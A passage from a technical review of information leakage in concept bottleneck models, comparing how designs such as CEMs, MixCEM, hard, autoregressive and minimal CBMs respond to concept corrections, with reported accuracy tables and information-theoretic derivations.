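where R_S is the average task loss after the correction and R_∅ is the average loss without any correction. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, R_∅ is 0.018. Confirming only the fur raises the loss to about 4.0, while confirming both concepts raises it to only 0.69. Correcting some of the concepts can therefore do more harm than correcting all of them. Verghese and colleagues consider partial corrections the more realistic case, since a model may have hundreds of concepts and users will rarely check them all.

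### Which value should replace the unit's own?

For logit units, Koh and colleagues' rule replaces the unit's value with the 95th percentile of its training values for "present" and the 5th percentile for "absent". What these values mean depends on how common the concept is. Suppose a unit ranks its concept perfectly:

- If half the training images contain the concept, the top 5% of all values are the top 10% of the values for those images. Entering "present" therefore gives the unit a higher score than 90% of the images that really contain the concept.
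- If a tenth of the images contain it, the 95th percentile is the median score for those images.
- If only 3% contain it, the 95th percentile comes from an image without the concept. A user who enters "present" then writes in a score that means "absent".

A head that has learned to use small differences between scores will also respond to these differences.

Koh and colleagues describe the rule as ad hoc and suspect that it partly explains why their joint and sequential bird models responded less well to corrections than the independent one. When they gave the joint model's head probabilities as input, which a user can set directly to 0 or 1, corrections worked better, but the model was less accurate when no corrections were made.

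The independent model has another advantage, because its head learned from true concept values, which are what a correction supplies. On the knee X-rays, where the rule isn't needed, the independent model was slightly less accurate than the others before any correction and the most accurate after all ten. Corrections helped less when the head was linear, even in the independent model, and this result remains unexplained.

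Almudévar and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a leaking unit has no well-defined value for a given concept. If a unit carried only its concept, knowing the concept would be enough to choose the replacement value, but a leaking unit's value also depends on the rest of the input. In the medical example, "no fever" corresponds to 0.1 for some patients and 0.3 for others. A replacement of 0.2 or less gives the wrong answer for patients with only a rash, and a higher one gives the wrong answer for patients with neither symptom, so no single value can keep the accuracy above 75%.

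They also object that converting a probability back into a logit ignores how often each value occurs. By Bayes' rule, the distribution of a unit's values z among inputs with concept value c is

p(z | c) = p(c | z) · p(z) / p(c)

A very high logit makes the concept almost certain, so p(c | z) is close to 1, but p(z) may be tiny because the encoder rarely produces such a value. If most images with the concept have logits near 3, a typical replacement would be about 3. A developer could estimate the replacement by averaging the unit's values over training images that contain the concept. This would avoid unrealistic values but wouldn't solve the basic problem, since the average for "no fever" is 0.2, which again gives the wrong answer for patients with only a rash.

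Almudévar and colleagues tested corrections on three image datasets, starting with the concepts that each model predicted least confidently. Correcting several concepts could increase the error of ordinary CBMs. On animal photographs, where all the models held little surplus information, the different designs responded almost identically to corrections. One would expect this contrast if leakage causes the increase in error.

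### Similar accuracy, different responses

Parisini and colleagues looked for pairs of models that seem equally good until someone corrects them. The last column of the table gives the intervention score, which is how much worse the model's head performs on the true concepts than a new head trained on them.

| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
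| Three coordinates | Soft, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.00 |
| Three coordinates | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.30 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.00 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.14 |
| Computer-generated rooms | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.00 |
| Computer-generated rooms | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.67 |

On all three datasets, a new head trained on the true concepts is 100% accurate. After full correction, the leakier models were therefore only about 70%, 86% and 33% accurate.

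In the last pair, the model with λ = 0.01 already predicted every concept correctly, so the corrections changed none of the concept predictions that a user would see. They only moved each unit's output to exactly 0 or 1, yet task accuracy fell from 100% to 33%.

The first pair compares a soft model with a logit model, so part of the 0.30 may come from the choice of replacement value. Within each of the other two pairs, the models use the same kind of unit and differ only in λ.

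### Why a good response does not rule out leakage

A high intervention score is good evidence of leakage, but a slight drop in accuracy during a series of corrections is weaker evidence. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that the accuracy of an independent CBM levelled off and then fell slightly after several corrections. This model's head learned from true concepts, so it can't have learned to use leaked information. The researchers corrected the most helpful concepts first, so the last corrections helped least, and errors in the annotations might explain the drop.

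Accuracy can also rise when someone corrects a leaking unit. A correction can fix a wrong concept prediction and erase useful extra information at the same time, and accuracy rises as long as the gains from these fixes exceed the losses. A steady rise is therefore ambiguous, though *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* interprets it as a sign of minimal leakage.

*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) reports both outcomes in joint CBMs with soft units trained on incomplete concept sets. With 22 of the 112 bird concepts, full correction raised task accuracy from 56.5% to 79.6%. A separate network that received only the true values of these concepts reached 87.6%, 8 points higher. Part of this gap may arise because the CBM's head was linear and the separate network was not. With 9 of the 85 concepts for animal photographs, full correction lowered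 accuracy from 76.3% to 69.6%.

Vector models show most clearly that a model can leak and still respond well to correction. On the same incomplete bird task, correcting every concept raised a CEM's accuracy from 74.4% to 92.1%. This is 4.5 points more than the separate network achieved with the true concepts, so the CEM must still have been using other information.

Correcting a concept in a CEM leaves the extra information in place, because the correction only selects one of the concept's two vectors, and both can carry information about the species. The random interventions during training teach the head to work with the selected vectors. CEMs trained without these interventions usually respond only mildly to corrections.

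Parisini and colleagues found that CEMs with severe leakage can have an intervention score of zero, so they reject the score as a measure of leakage in these models. Espinosa Zarlenga sees a leaking model's good response to corrections as an advantage and argues that developers should train leaking models to respond this way.

Another test is to enter wrong concept values on purpose, which should make a model that relies on its concepts do worse. On the bird photographs, Huang and colleagues found that a CEM gained less from correct values than an ordinary CBM and lost less from wrong values than another of their models, LDCBM. They interpret this as a difference in how strongly the models respond to their concepts, not as a direct measurement of leakage.

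### Inputs unlike the training data

Surplus information that survives a correction can become harmful when an input differs from the training data. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. They took models trained on clean photographs and tested them on noisy ones, in which up to 10% of the colour values were changed to the minimum or maximum. People can usually still recognise concepts in such pictures, so corrections ought to be especially useful here.

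The table shows task accuracy for the two incomplete concept sets, before any correction and after correcting every concept. MixCEM is the design the paper proposes as a remedy.

| Model | Birds, clean | Birds, noisy | Animals, clean | Animals, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM | 56.5% → 79.6% | 5.4% → 79.6% | 76.3% → 69.6% | 15.4% → 69.6% |
| CBM with free units | 72.1% → 87.5% | 4.8% → 24.3% | 89.4% → 92.4% | 18.1% → 28.6% |
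| CEM | 74.4% → 92.1% | 6.8% → 44.6% | 90.1% → 96.7% | 17.4% → 35.5% |
| MixCEM | 74.6% → 96.6% | 11.6% → 90.4% | 88.7% → 98.5% | 16.7% → 83.7% |
| True concepts only | 87.6% | 87.6% | 76.4% | 76.4% |

Before correction, every model did badly on noisy photographs. After full correction, the ordinary CBM was as accurate on noisy photographs as on clean ones, because its units held only 0s and 1s and nothing from the photograph reached the head. However, removing the leaked information lowered its accuracy on clean animal photographs.

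The CEM had the opposite pattern. On noisy bird photographs it reached only 44.6% accuracy even with every concept corrected, although the true concepts alone are enough for 87.6%. Its vectors still depended on the noisy photograph, so the head received values unlike those it was trained on. When the researchers plotted the vectors after full correction, those for clean and noisy photographs still formed separate groups. Free units caused the same problem, since correcting the concepts leaves the free units unchanged.

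Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues propose a minimum standard called bounded intervenability. After a user corrects any set of concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that uses only those concepts. With all concepts corrected, the CEM meets this standard on clean photographs but not on noisy ones. The ordinary CBM fails it on both.

### How MixCEM limits the harm

MixCEM tries to use surplus information only when an input resembles the training data. It splits each concept vector into a global part, which is the same for every input, and a residual part, which the network computes from the input. For the "present" vector,

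c⁺ = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p̂)) · r⁺(x)

where c̄⁺ is the global part, r⁺(x) is the residual and H(p̂) is the entropy, in bits, of the predicted probability that the concept is present. The "absent" vector has the same form. If the probability is 0.99, the entropy is 0.08 and 92% of the residual passes through. At 0.9, 53% passes, and at 0.5, none does.

This works because concept predictions tend to be less certain on noisy photographs. After training, the researchers also adjusted the probabilities on separate data, because an overconfident encoder would let too much of the residual through. The model then mixes the two vectors as a CEM does, and a correction again selects one of them.

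Training adds another term to the loss, which is the task loss when the head receives only the global vectors, selected by the true concept labels. This teaches the head to predict without the residuals. Training also removes residuals at random. After training, the model averages 50 predictions, each with different residuals removed.

With every concept corrected, MixCEM was about twice as accurate as the CEM on noisy bird photographs and more than twice as accurate on noisy animal photographs. With only 60% of the bird concepts corrected, it was still more accurate, reaching 68.6% on noisy photographs, compared with 49.5% for the ordinary CBM and 29.7% for the CEM. Without any corrections it reached only 11.6%, so it still depends heavily on users' corrections.

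The advantage also appeared with blurred, rotated and shrunken photographs. On photographs shrunk to a quarter of their size, MixCEM was up to about 20 points more accurate than CEMs after full correction. The results were weaker on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of objects and animals, with concept labels from CLIP. MixCEM did not meet the minimum standard on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures. The researchers attribute this to errors in the concept labels.

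Photographs with misleading backgrounds are clear, unlike noisy ones, so they pose a different problem. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto one kind of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. CBMs misclassified 48% to 50% of the test photographs, compared with 63% for a network without concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues repeated this test with only 22 concepts. After full correction, MixCEM was over 10 points more accurate than IntCEM, a CEM with extra training for corrections.

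MixCEM limits the harm from leakage but does not remove it. On clean bird photographs, its accuracy after full correction is 9 points above what the true concepts support, so the residuals still carry extra information. Uncertainty is also only an indirect sign of an unfamiliar input, so if the encoder makes a confident prediction on an unfamiliar photograph, most of the residual reaches the head.

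Another experiment confirms that a good response to correction reveals little about the concept predictions. When the researchers removed the concept loss, corrections still raised MixCEM's accuracy substantially, because the additional loss term had trained the head on true concept labels, whatever the encoder predicted.

Corrections also require a person who can recognise the concept. If damage to an image hides the wing, nobody can correct the wing-colour units, and their residuals may still cause the head to make a wrong prediction.

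## Can a unit be made to carry only its own concept?

MixCEM leaves surplus information in its vectors and limits the damage it does. Other remedies are designed to keep the surplus out of the units, or at least away from the head. (GlanceNets reject unfamiliar inputs, which does neither for familiar ones.) These remedies succeed to different degrees, and all of them reduce accuracy when the concepts leave out something the task needs.

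### Hard units with independent training

The simplest remedy for leakage is to train the units and the head independently, so that no task gradient distorts the units and the head never learns to use graded scores. Hard units then pass the head only 0s and 1s.

The hard CBM in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* sets each unit to 0 or 1 by random draw instead of by rounding. If the encoder gives "black wing" a probability of 0.7, the unit is 1 in about 140 of 200 draws. The model runs the head on every draw and averages the 200 predictions. The average still reflects the encoder's probability, but the head has only learned to predict from true concept values, so it can't extract extra information from the difference between 0.70 and 0.72.

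Hard units can still leak information through their errors, and a large set of hard units can identify the label, as the random concepts did. Hard units also lose accuracy when concepts depend on one another. For example, if fur and scales each have a probability of 0.5 in an unclear photograph, drawing their values separately gives the animal both in a quarter of cases and neither in another quarter.

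### Predicting concepts one after another

An autoregressive encoder avoids impossible combinations by predicting the concepts in sequence. It uses both the image and the values it has already drawn:

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) · p(c₂ | x, c₁) · … · p(c_k | x, c₁, …, c_{k−1})

If it draws "fur: yes", it can then give scales a probability near 0.

A correction has to affect earlier concepts as well as later ones. The model draws the uncorrected concepts as usual, sets the corrected one to the user's answer, and weights each draw by the probability it had given to that answer. If a user says the animal has scales, the draws with fur get a weight near 0, so the model also stops predicting fur.

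The researchers tested this on the birds and on hospital records from 17,289 patients. The hospital task was to predict a warning score from 0 to 15, using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". Both concept sets were complete. Concept accuracy here is the share of examples for which every concept is predicted correctly.

| Model | Patients: concepts | Patients: task | Birds: concepts | Birds: task |
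|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 38.7% | 45.9% | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model predicted concepts most accurately on both datasets and came within a point of the best joint model on the bird dataset. Corrections also improved it the most, while they made the joint models worse.

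Leakage does not explain all the differences in concept accuracy. The soft independent encoder and the ordinary hard encoder both learn from concept labels alone, but they scored 48.1% and 68.0% respectively on the bird data. The soft model trained for 60 passes through that data and the hard model for 150. On the patient records, both trained for 20 passes and had identical concept accuracy.

Labelling the bird concepts by species probably also favours the autoregressive model, because an encoder that learns which combinations of concepts occur has almost learned the list of species. This would explain why the model's concept accuracy and task accuracy are nearly equal. Labelling each photograph individually would make the test harder.

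In a separate comparison on the birds, Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023, *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*) measured accuracies of 81.6% for the autoregressive model, 80.1% for a joint CBM and 82.3% for a network without concepts. On animal photographs, the three were within a percentage point. The autoregressive model therefore loses little accuracy when the concepts are good, but it takes about five times as long to train as a soft model on the birds, and seven times as long on the patient records.

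Hard values remove extra information from what the head receives, but they don't change the encoder's scores. Almudévar and colleagues measured this on MPI3D. The scores behind an autoregressive model's hard units removed 28.2% of the uncertainty about the left-out factor that mattered to the task, almost exactly as much as a joint CBM's units did. A developer who displays these scores, or later trains a new head on them, makes the extra information available again.

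### A penalty on everything except the concept

Almudévar and colleagues' own remedy, the minimal CBM, acts on the unit itself by adding a penalty on I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ), which is zero for a minimal unit. Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a real network, so the penalty uses an upper bound instead.

They first make the unit random. For an input x, the encoder computes a mean μⱼ(x), and the unit's value is that mean plus normally distributed noise with variance σ². The information can then be written as an average over the training data:

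I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = average of D( p(zⱼ | x) ‖ p(zⱼ | cⱼ) )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are the same. The formula compares the unit's distribution for one image with its distribution over all images that have the same concept value. If the two always match, the unit carries no information about the image beyond the concept's value.

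The second distribution, p(zⱼ | cⱼ), is unknown. Replacing it with any chosen distribution q(zⱼ | cⱼ) gives

average of D( p(zⱼ | x) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ) ) = I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) + average of D( p(zⱼ | cⱼ) ‖ q(zⱼ | cⱼ) )

The last term can't be negative, so the left side is at least as large as the information. Reducing the left side therefore limits the leak.

The final step is to choose q. Almudévar and colleagues use a normal distribution centred on a target t(cⱼ) that depends only on the concept's value. If it has the same variance as the unit's noise, the divergence between the two normal distributions is

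D = (μⱼ(x) − t(cⱼ))² / (2σ²)

The penalty is thus a squared distance between the unit's mean and the target for its concept. For a yes-or-no concept the targets are 3 and −3, and for a graded concept the target is three times its value. With γ as the weight of the penalty, the training loss becomes

task loss + λ · concept losses + γ · squared distances to the targets

The noise is essential because without it, a squared-distance penalty would only shrink the shifts, as a larger λ does, and the head could amplify them again. With noise of variance 1, shifting the mean by 0.1 in either direction adds a penalty of ½ × 0.1² = 0.005 nats, so the shift can carry at most 0.007 bits. A head that amplifies the shift also amplifies the noise.

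The penalty also applies to leaks that scores for single units and pairs miss. In the invented case where two units split the label between them, each unit shifts according to something other than its own concept. The penalty therefore applies to both units, even though neither shift reveals the label alone.

However, the penalty can reach zero only if the image shows clearly whether the concept is present. If the concept has probability p of being present given the image, the mean with the lowest expected penalty is 3p − 3(1 − p), which is 1.8 for p = 0.8 and 0 for p = 0.5. The unit then varies with the encoder's uncertainty, much as a soft unit does, and that uncertainty can carry information about the label.

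### What the minimal CBM removes, and what it costs

On five image datasets, Almudévar and colleagues left some task-relevant factors or attributes out of the concept set. The first figure in each cell is the share of uncertainty about the omitted factors or attributes that the units removed once the true concepts were known, and the second is task accuracy.

| Dataset | Joint CBM | Minimal, low γ | Minimal, medium γ | Minimal, high γ |
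|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1%, 99.9% | 10.7%, 92.7% | 6.7%, 46.0% | 0.0%, 24.9% |
| Computer-generated rooms | 18.1%, 100% | 2.5%, 100% | 0.2%, 32.2% | 0.0%, 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5%, 73.8% | 18.0%, 72.4% | 18.1%, 70.8% | 17.6%, 70.5% |
| Bird photographs | 3.8%, 77.6% | 3.4%, 78.3% | 2.8%, 77.4% | 2.4%, 73.5% |
| Animal photographs | 1.4%, 91.1% | 1.0%, 90.6% | 0.9%, 90.1% | 0.7%, 88.7% |

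On the two artificial datasets, a strong penalty removed all measurable surplus information. Even the lowest γ removed all information about a factor irrelevant to the task, since keeping it does not lower the loss. On the three sets of real photographs, a high γ lowered average concept accuracy by at most half a point.

The measure can miss leaked information that is not about the left-out factors, as the result for the rooms at low γ shows. The task was to identify an object's shape, and the left-out factors were the colours of the floor and walls. The units removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about these colours, so the measure detected almost no leakage. But the model identified every shape, and the concepts alone support an accuracy of about 30%, so the units must have carried the shape itself.

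On CIFAR-10, the penalty removed very little leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all of it is difficult on varied images. The dataset's concept labels came from CLIP, and the model predicted them with only 85% accuracy, so many units probably stayed between their targets.

The experiments also don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the noise. Unlike the joint CBMs, the minimal CBMs had noisy units, and noise alone makes small variations harder to use. A joint CBM with the same noise and γ = 0 would be the right comparison.

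Corrections become simpler because every concept value has a target. A user who marks a concept as absent sets its unit to −3, without needing the percentile rule. At low and medium γ, minimal CBMs responded better to corrections than the other designs, especially when only some concepts were corrected.

### Averaging yes-or-no votes

Hard units discard the encoder's uncertainty, even though that uncertainty can be useful. Lockhart and colleagues tried to keep it with dropout, which switches off random neurons and is normally used only during training. They run the encoder many times with dropout on. Each run gives a 0 or a 1 for every concept, and each concept's unit takes the average of its results across the runs.

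On one of their artificial datasets with uninformative concepts, labels could be predicted with 86% accuracy from soft units but only 50% from averaged votes. Averaging the probabilities instead of the votes brought the leak back, with 84% accuracy. On a second dataset, the examples with one of the two labels lay where the concept was impossible to determine, so uncertainty about the concept was a clue to the label. Accuracy there was 52% with rounded units and 95% with averaged votes.

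Lockhart and colleagues conclude that averaged votes contain no leaked information, but this holds only if uncertainty does not count as leakage. By the inequality for concept-task leakage, the unit in the second dataset does leak. Far from the decision boundary, every run gives the same answer, so the averaged votes do not vary, but they still vary close to it.

### Confining leakage to parts of a decision tree

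Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, allow some leakage but show where it occurs. Their head is a decision tree, which sorts examples by a series of yes-or-no questions. They build it in three steps:

1. They train a tree on the true concept values and stop splitting when a group would become too small. Each final group holds examples that this tree can't separate further.
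2. For each group, they try to grow a further tree under the same size limit. This tree also receives the encoder's probabilities for the concepts that led to the group.
3. They attach any new splits to the original tree and mark them as leaky.

Because the size limit is unchanged, a new split must come from the extra information in the probabilities. The drop in the label's entropy at that split is an estimate of how much information leaked.

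In one example, the true concepts could not separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers, but the extended tree did so by testing whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was below 70%. A user can accept this rule or keep the original tree's less specific answer.

The method prevents most of the leakage, but it also loses most of the accuracy that leakage provides. With 45 bird concepts, the original tree identified 46.5% of the birds and the extended tree 47.4%. A tree that could use probabilities from the first question reached 55.6%, and a network without concepts reached 84.4%.

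Attaching the same kind of tree to a jointly trained encoder raises accuracy but leaks much more information. In a test on three handwritten digits, one group's accuracy rose from 45% to 58% with an encoder trained on concepts alone, using a split that gained 0.23 bits of information. With a joint encoder, it rose to 81%, using a split that gained 0.97 bits. Joint training had evidently stored much of the digit's identity in the probabilities. The tree shows this leakage for each group, though Ragkousis and Parbhoo note that large trees are hard to inspect.

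### Replacing the head with a fixed table

*Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) removes the trained head. GPT-4 lists five visible parts for each class and six descriptions of each part, such as "pointed beak". A fixed table records which descriptions belong to which class, and a class's score is the sum of the probabilities of its descriptions. CLIP labels each training image with the two best-fitting descriptions of each part, chosen only from the list for the image's true class. The encoder learns from these labels and from the task loss.

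This prevents the trick with cats and dogs. If both classes list fur and a tail, both scores contain the same sum, so no difference between the two units can separate the classes. Only descriptions that the classes don't share can affect which class scores higher.

But the argument doesn't cover what the units for those other descriptions carry. Their training labels depend on the class, the problem De Santis and colleagues identified in the VLG-CBM. A unit for a description that fits only one species can therefore become a detector for that species, and the task loss also pushes it toward this.

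The model's accuracy is another reason for doubt, since it came within a point of an unrestricted classifier's on all four datasets. As evidence against leakage, Sun and colleagues removed the most important concepts and found that accuracy fell faster than in other models. This shows that the model depends on those units, but accuracy would also fall faster if each unit encoded a class.

### Newer training penalties

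*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* reports higher task accuracy and lower impurity scores for six kinds of CBM on three image datasets. Its training penalises the information that the units carry about the input and preserves the information they carry about the label. The first quantity has two parts:

I(Zⱼ; X) = I(Zⱼ; Cⱼ) + I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ)

The minimal CBM penalises only the second part, the surplus. Penalising the sum also penalises information about the unit's own concept, though the concept labels counteract this. Preserving information about the task label protects surplus that helps with the task. The method should therefore remove irrelevant details more reliably than it removes concept-task leakage, which would fit with its higher task accuracy.

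*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* adds a loss to reduce concept-task leakage, and inter-concept leakage also fell substantially. This is plausible because information about another concept often enters a unit only because it helps predict the label. In the medical example, the fever unit carries information about the rash for this reason.

The same model uses a more flexible head, which learns a separate curve for each concept's contribution to each class. People can still read the curves. But if the head simply adds the contributions, curves have no advantage over straight lines for yes-or-no concepts, because the concept's true value can be only one of two, and a straight line can pass through any two points. The extra flexibility applies only to the values in between, which carry the surplus information.

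Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou also present their method as a response to leakage. One of its losses makes internal features similar for examples with the same concept value and perpendicular for examples with different values. Another trains the same features to predict the task label directly. The model correctly identified 84.1% of the birds, more than the network without concepts. They also report better concept accuracy, but that can't show whether leakage fell. The second loss could easily increase leakage by putting task information where the concept units can use it.

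### Why purity costs accuracy

No training method can avoid one limit. Suppose the image determines every concept. A network that uses the whole image can at best reduce its average task loss to H(Y | X), while a model that uses only the concepts can at best reach H(Y | C). The difference is

H(Y | C) − H(Y | X) = I(Y; X | C)

When the concept set is incomplete, this difference is above zero, so a model whose units carry only their concepts can't match the best unrestricted network. In the three-coordinate experiment with one concept missing, the difference is 0.5 bits, which is why the best possible accuracy was 75%.

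Several methods reached this limit in Almudévar and colleagues' experiments. On MPI3D, the autoregressive model and a stochastic CBM (which models correlations between concepts) both reached 24.2% accuracy, and the minimal CBM with high γ was about as accurate. On the rooms, the first two reached 29.7% and the minimal CBM reached 30.1%. These methods restrict information in different ways, so their similar accuracy suggests that the concepts set the limit.

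*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes a completeness score that warns of this limit:

completeness = I(Y; C) / I(Y; C, X)

The completeness score is 1 if the concepts contain everything the image reveals about the label, and 0.5 in the three-coordinate case. To estimate it, the researchers add free yes-or-no units to an autoregressive CBM and compare its predictions with and without them. With the free units, the model was about as accurate as a joint CBM when the concepts were incomplete. The free units then hold the information missing from the concepts, but people can't readily interpret it, and the developer has to keep these units from duplicating the concepts.

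### Checks before and during training

Parisini and colleagues recommend testing how well the concepts predict the task label before training a CBM. The developer trains several heads on the true concept values, starting with a linear one. If a more complex head does much better, the linear head is too simple. If even complex heads do badly, the concepts are probably incomplete. Both problems lower accuracy and increase leakage, so the developer can't tell them apart by testing only one head.

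In the researchers' own experiments on five datasets, heads trained on all the true concepts were at least 99.9% accurate. When the researchers removed some of the concepts, accuracy fell to between 66% and 84%. On three tasks that were too complex for a linear head, linear heads reached between 69% and 86%.

Parisini and colleagues conclude that a task doesn't suit a concept-based approach with a given dataset if the concepts are incomplete and no more annotations are available. They mention vectors and free units as alternatives, but warn that a model may then bypass its concepts.

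The next choice is the form of the unit, which should not carry much more information than the label. Hard or soft units suit yes-or-no concepts, while logits are more reasonable for concepts that vary continuously. An encoder that models the relations between concepts can reduce inter-concept leakage, but concept-task leakage remains possible unless the model also converts its predictions to hard values.

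For soft units, the developer can train models with several values of λ and use the CTL and ICL scores to choose among them. A higher λ is not always better. On the three-coordinate data, only three of five training runs exceeded 90% task accuracy at each of λ = 10, 20 and 50. On the rooms, leakage rose again when λ was very high.

Parisini and colleagues also suggest training a network without concepts to see how well the input supports the task at all.

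## Should all leakage be removed?

Most researchers treat leakage as a defect, even though removing it lowers accuracy when the concept set is incomplete. Espinosa Zarlenga, however, argues that developers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it, because concept sets are usually incomplete in practice and users rarely accept a large loss of accuracy.

Critics say leakage makes corrections unreliable, makes models less interpretable, and leaves them vulnerable to misleading shortcuts and unfamiliar inputs. Espinosa Zarlenga disputes the claims about corrections and interpretability. He accepts that shortcuts and unfamiliar inputs are a danger, but considers them a problem of neural networks in general. The results on the noisy bird photographs suggest that leakage adds to the problem, because vectors and free units still caused errors after every concept had been corrected.

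### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga defines a benign form of leakage by dividing each concept's representation Ĉᵢ into two parts. A correction replaces the concept part, C̄ᵢ, and leaves the residual part, Rᵢ, in place. In a model with free units, the concept units are the concept parts and the free units are a shared residual. With R for all the residuals together, and −i for "all concepts except i", leakage is benign if it meets two conditions:

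- **Sufficiency:** I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residuals hold all the information about the label that the input contains and the true concepts lack.
- **Localization:** I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The concept part tells the head as much about the label, beyond the rest of the representation, as the true concept does beyond the other true concepts.

(Almudévar and colleagues use "sufficient" differently, for a unit that contains everything about its own concept.)

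In the invented medical example, knowing the true value of "rash" adds 0.5 bits of information about the label beyond what the true value of "fever" provides. But the leaking fever unit already reveals the label, so the rash unit adds nothing. Localization therefore fails in this model, which was also one that corrections could harm.

The definition works less well when the missing information changes how much a concept matters. In the three-coordinate task, the label is "yes" if at least two of x, y and z are positive. Suppose the units for x and y are perfect and a free unit records only whether z is positive. When only the concept for y is known, the true concept for x adds 0.311 bits of information about the label. In the model, z is also known, so the unit for x adds 0.5 bits. The two sides of the localization condition therefore differ, even though every unit holds only the information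 it should.

### Training with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the joint loss. This full-intervention loss is the task loss when all the concepts are set to their true values:

L_int = average of L_Y( f(g(x | C := c)), y )

Here g(x | C := c) is the encoder's output after the corrections, and λ_int sets the weight of the term. The term requires only one more run of the head for each example. Adding it to a CEM lengthened training by about 10%.

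The link to sufficiency takes one step. After full correction, the head receives the true concepts and the residuals, so the lowest average cross-entropy it can reach is

H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

The data determine H(Y | C), so the encoder can lower this minimum only by putting more of the missing information into the residuals. The proof assumes that the head is flexible enough to use that information.

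An ordinary soft CBM has no residuals, because a correction overwrites the whole unit, so the added loss only trains the head on true concepts, as independent training does. In a test on animal photographs using 9 of the 85 concepts, joint soft CBMs trained with this loss were more accurate than independent ones before any correction, but the joint models' accuracy fell once corrections began.

Localization is harder to train for because mutual information is difficult to estimate for large representations. Espinosa Zarlenga expects localization to arise because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. During training with the added loss, the head repeatedly receives the true value of each concept in a fixed place. The simplest solution is to read the concept there and use the residuals for whatever is missing. Storing the concept a second time elsewhere would take the encoder more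 work for the same result.

As evidence, he trained a network with the added loss but no concept loss. He chose 22 of its inner units and overwrote them with true concept values during training. The network learned to respond to corrections, and its own values for these units predicted the concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%.

This only partly supports the argument. The AUC shows that the units carry information about their concepts, but localization also requires that the residuals not repeat that information. The ordinary task loss still rewards repetition, because a second copy of the information can compensate for the encoder's mistakes about concepts.

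### Twenty-two concepts and 500 free units

Espinosa Zarlenga's main experiment uses the bird photographs with 22 of the 112 concepts. He jointly trained a model with 500 free units, using the full-intervention loss (λ_int = 5), and compared it with an independent CBM, which has only the 22 concept units and leaks very little. Both models have linear heads.

The model with free units identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for the independent CBM. The two models predicted concepts about equally well, with average AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%. The model with free units also responded well to corrections, and after several it was more accurate than the independent CBM was with every concept corrected. Without the added loss, a model with 500 free units barely responded to corrections.

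He then compared the heads. For each species, he listed the five units with the largest weights in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists:

| Model compared with the independent CBM | Shared units among the top five |
|---|---|
| Another training run of the independent CBM | 4.45 |
| 500 free units, with the full-intervention loss | 4.31 |
| 500 free units, without it | 2.01 |

The difference between 4.45 and 4.31 is not statistically significant. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaking model uses its concepts in much the same way as the independent CBM does, and asks why only one of them should count as interpretable.

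### How much passes through the free units?

The five largest weights can match even if most of a decision depends on other units. Five concept units, each with a weight of 2, can add at most 10 to a species' score, since their values lie between 0 and 1. Five hundred free units, each with a weight of 0.1, can add up to 50 if their values lie in the same range, and none of their weights would be among the five largest. Free units also have no fixed range, so even one with a small weight may have a large effect.

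The free units raise accuracy by 25.7 percentage points. Since the two models predict concepts equally well, this gain must come largely from information that the displayed concepts don't give.

A more direct test is to remove the free units and see how often the prediction changes. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) defines the Sidechannel Independence Score as the share of inputs for which the prediction stays the same. With 5,000 test photographs, there is at least a 96% chance that the measured score is within two percentage points of the true one.

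Espinosa Zarlenga does not report this score, but his results suggest an upper limit. If his model without its free units were no more accurate than the independent CBM, removing those units would change the prediction for at least 25.7% of the photographs, so the score could be at most 74.3%.

Missing concepts also seem unlikely to be the main reason for the independent CBM's low accuracy. In Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' earlier tests on what appears to be the same task, the true concepts alone supported an accuracy of 87.6%, and a joint CBM reached 79.6% after full correction. The independent CBM's 47.6% is far below both figures, so most of its errors probably come from mispredicted concepts. The head can still fail with an average concept AUC of 93.9% because it needs a whole combination of concepts to be right.

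The free units may therefore help mainly by recognising species directly. A better concept encoder might achieve part of this gain without leakage, but probably not all of it.

### Correcting some of the concepts

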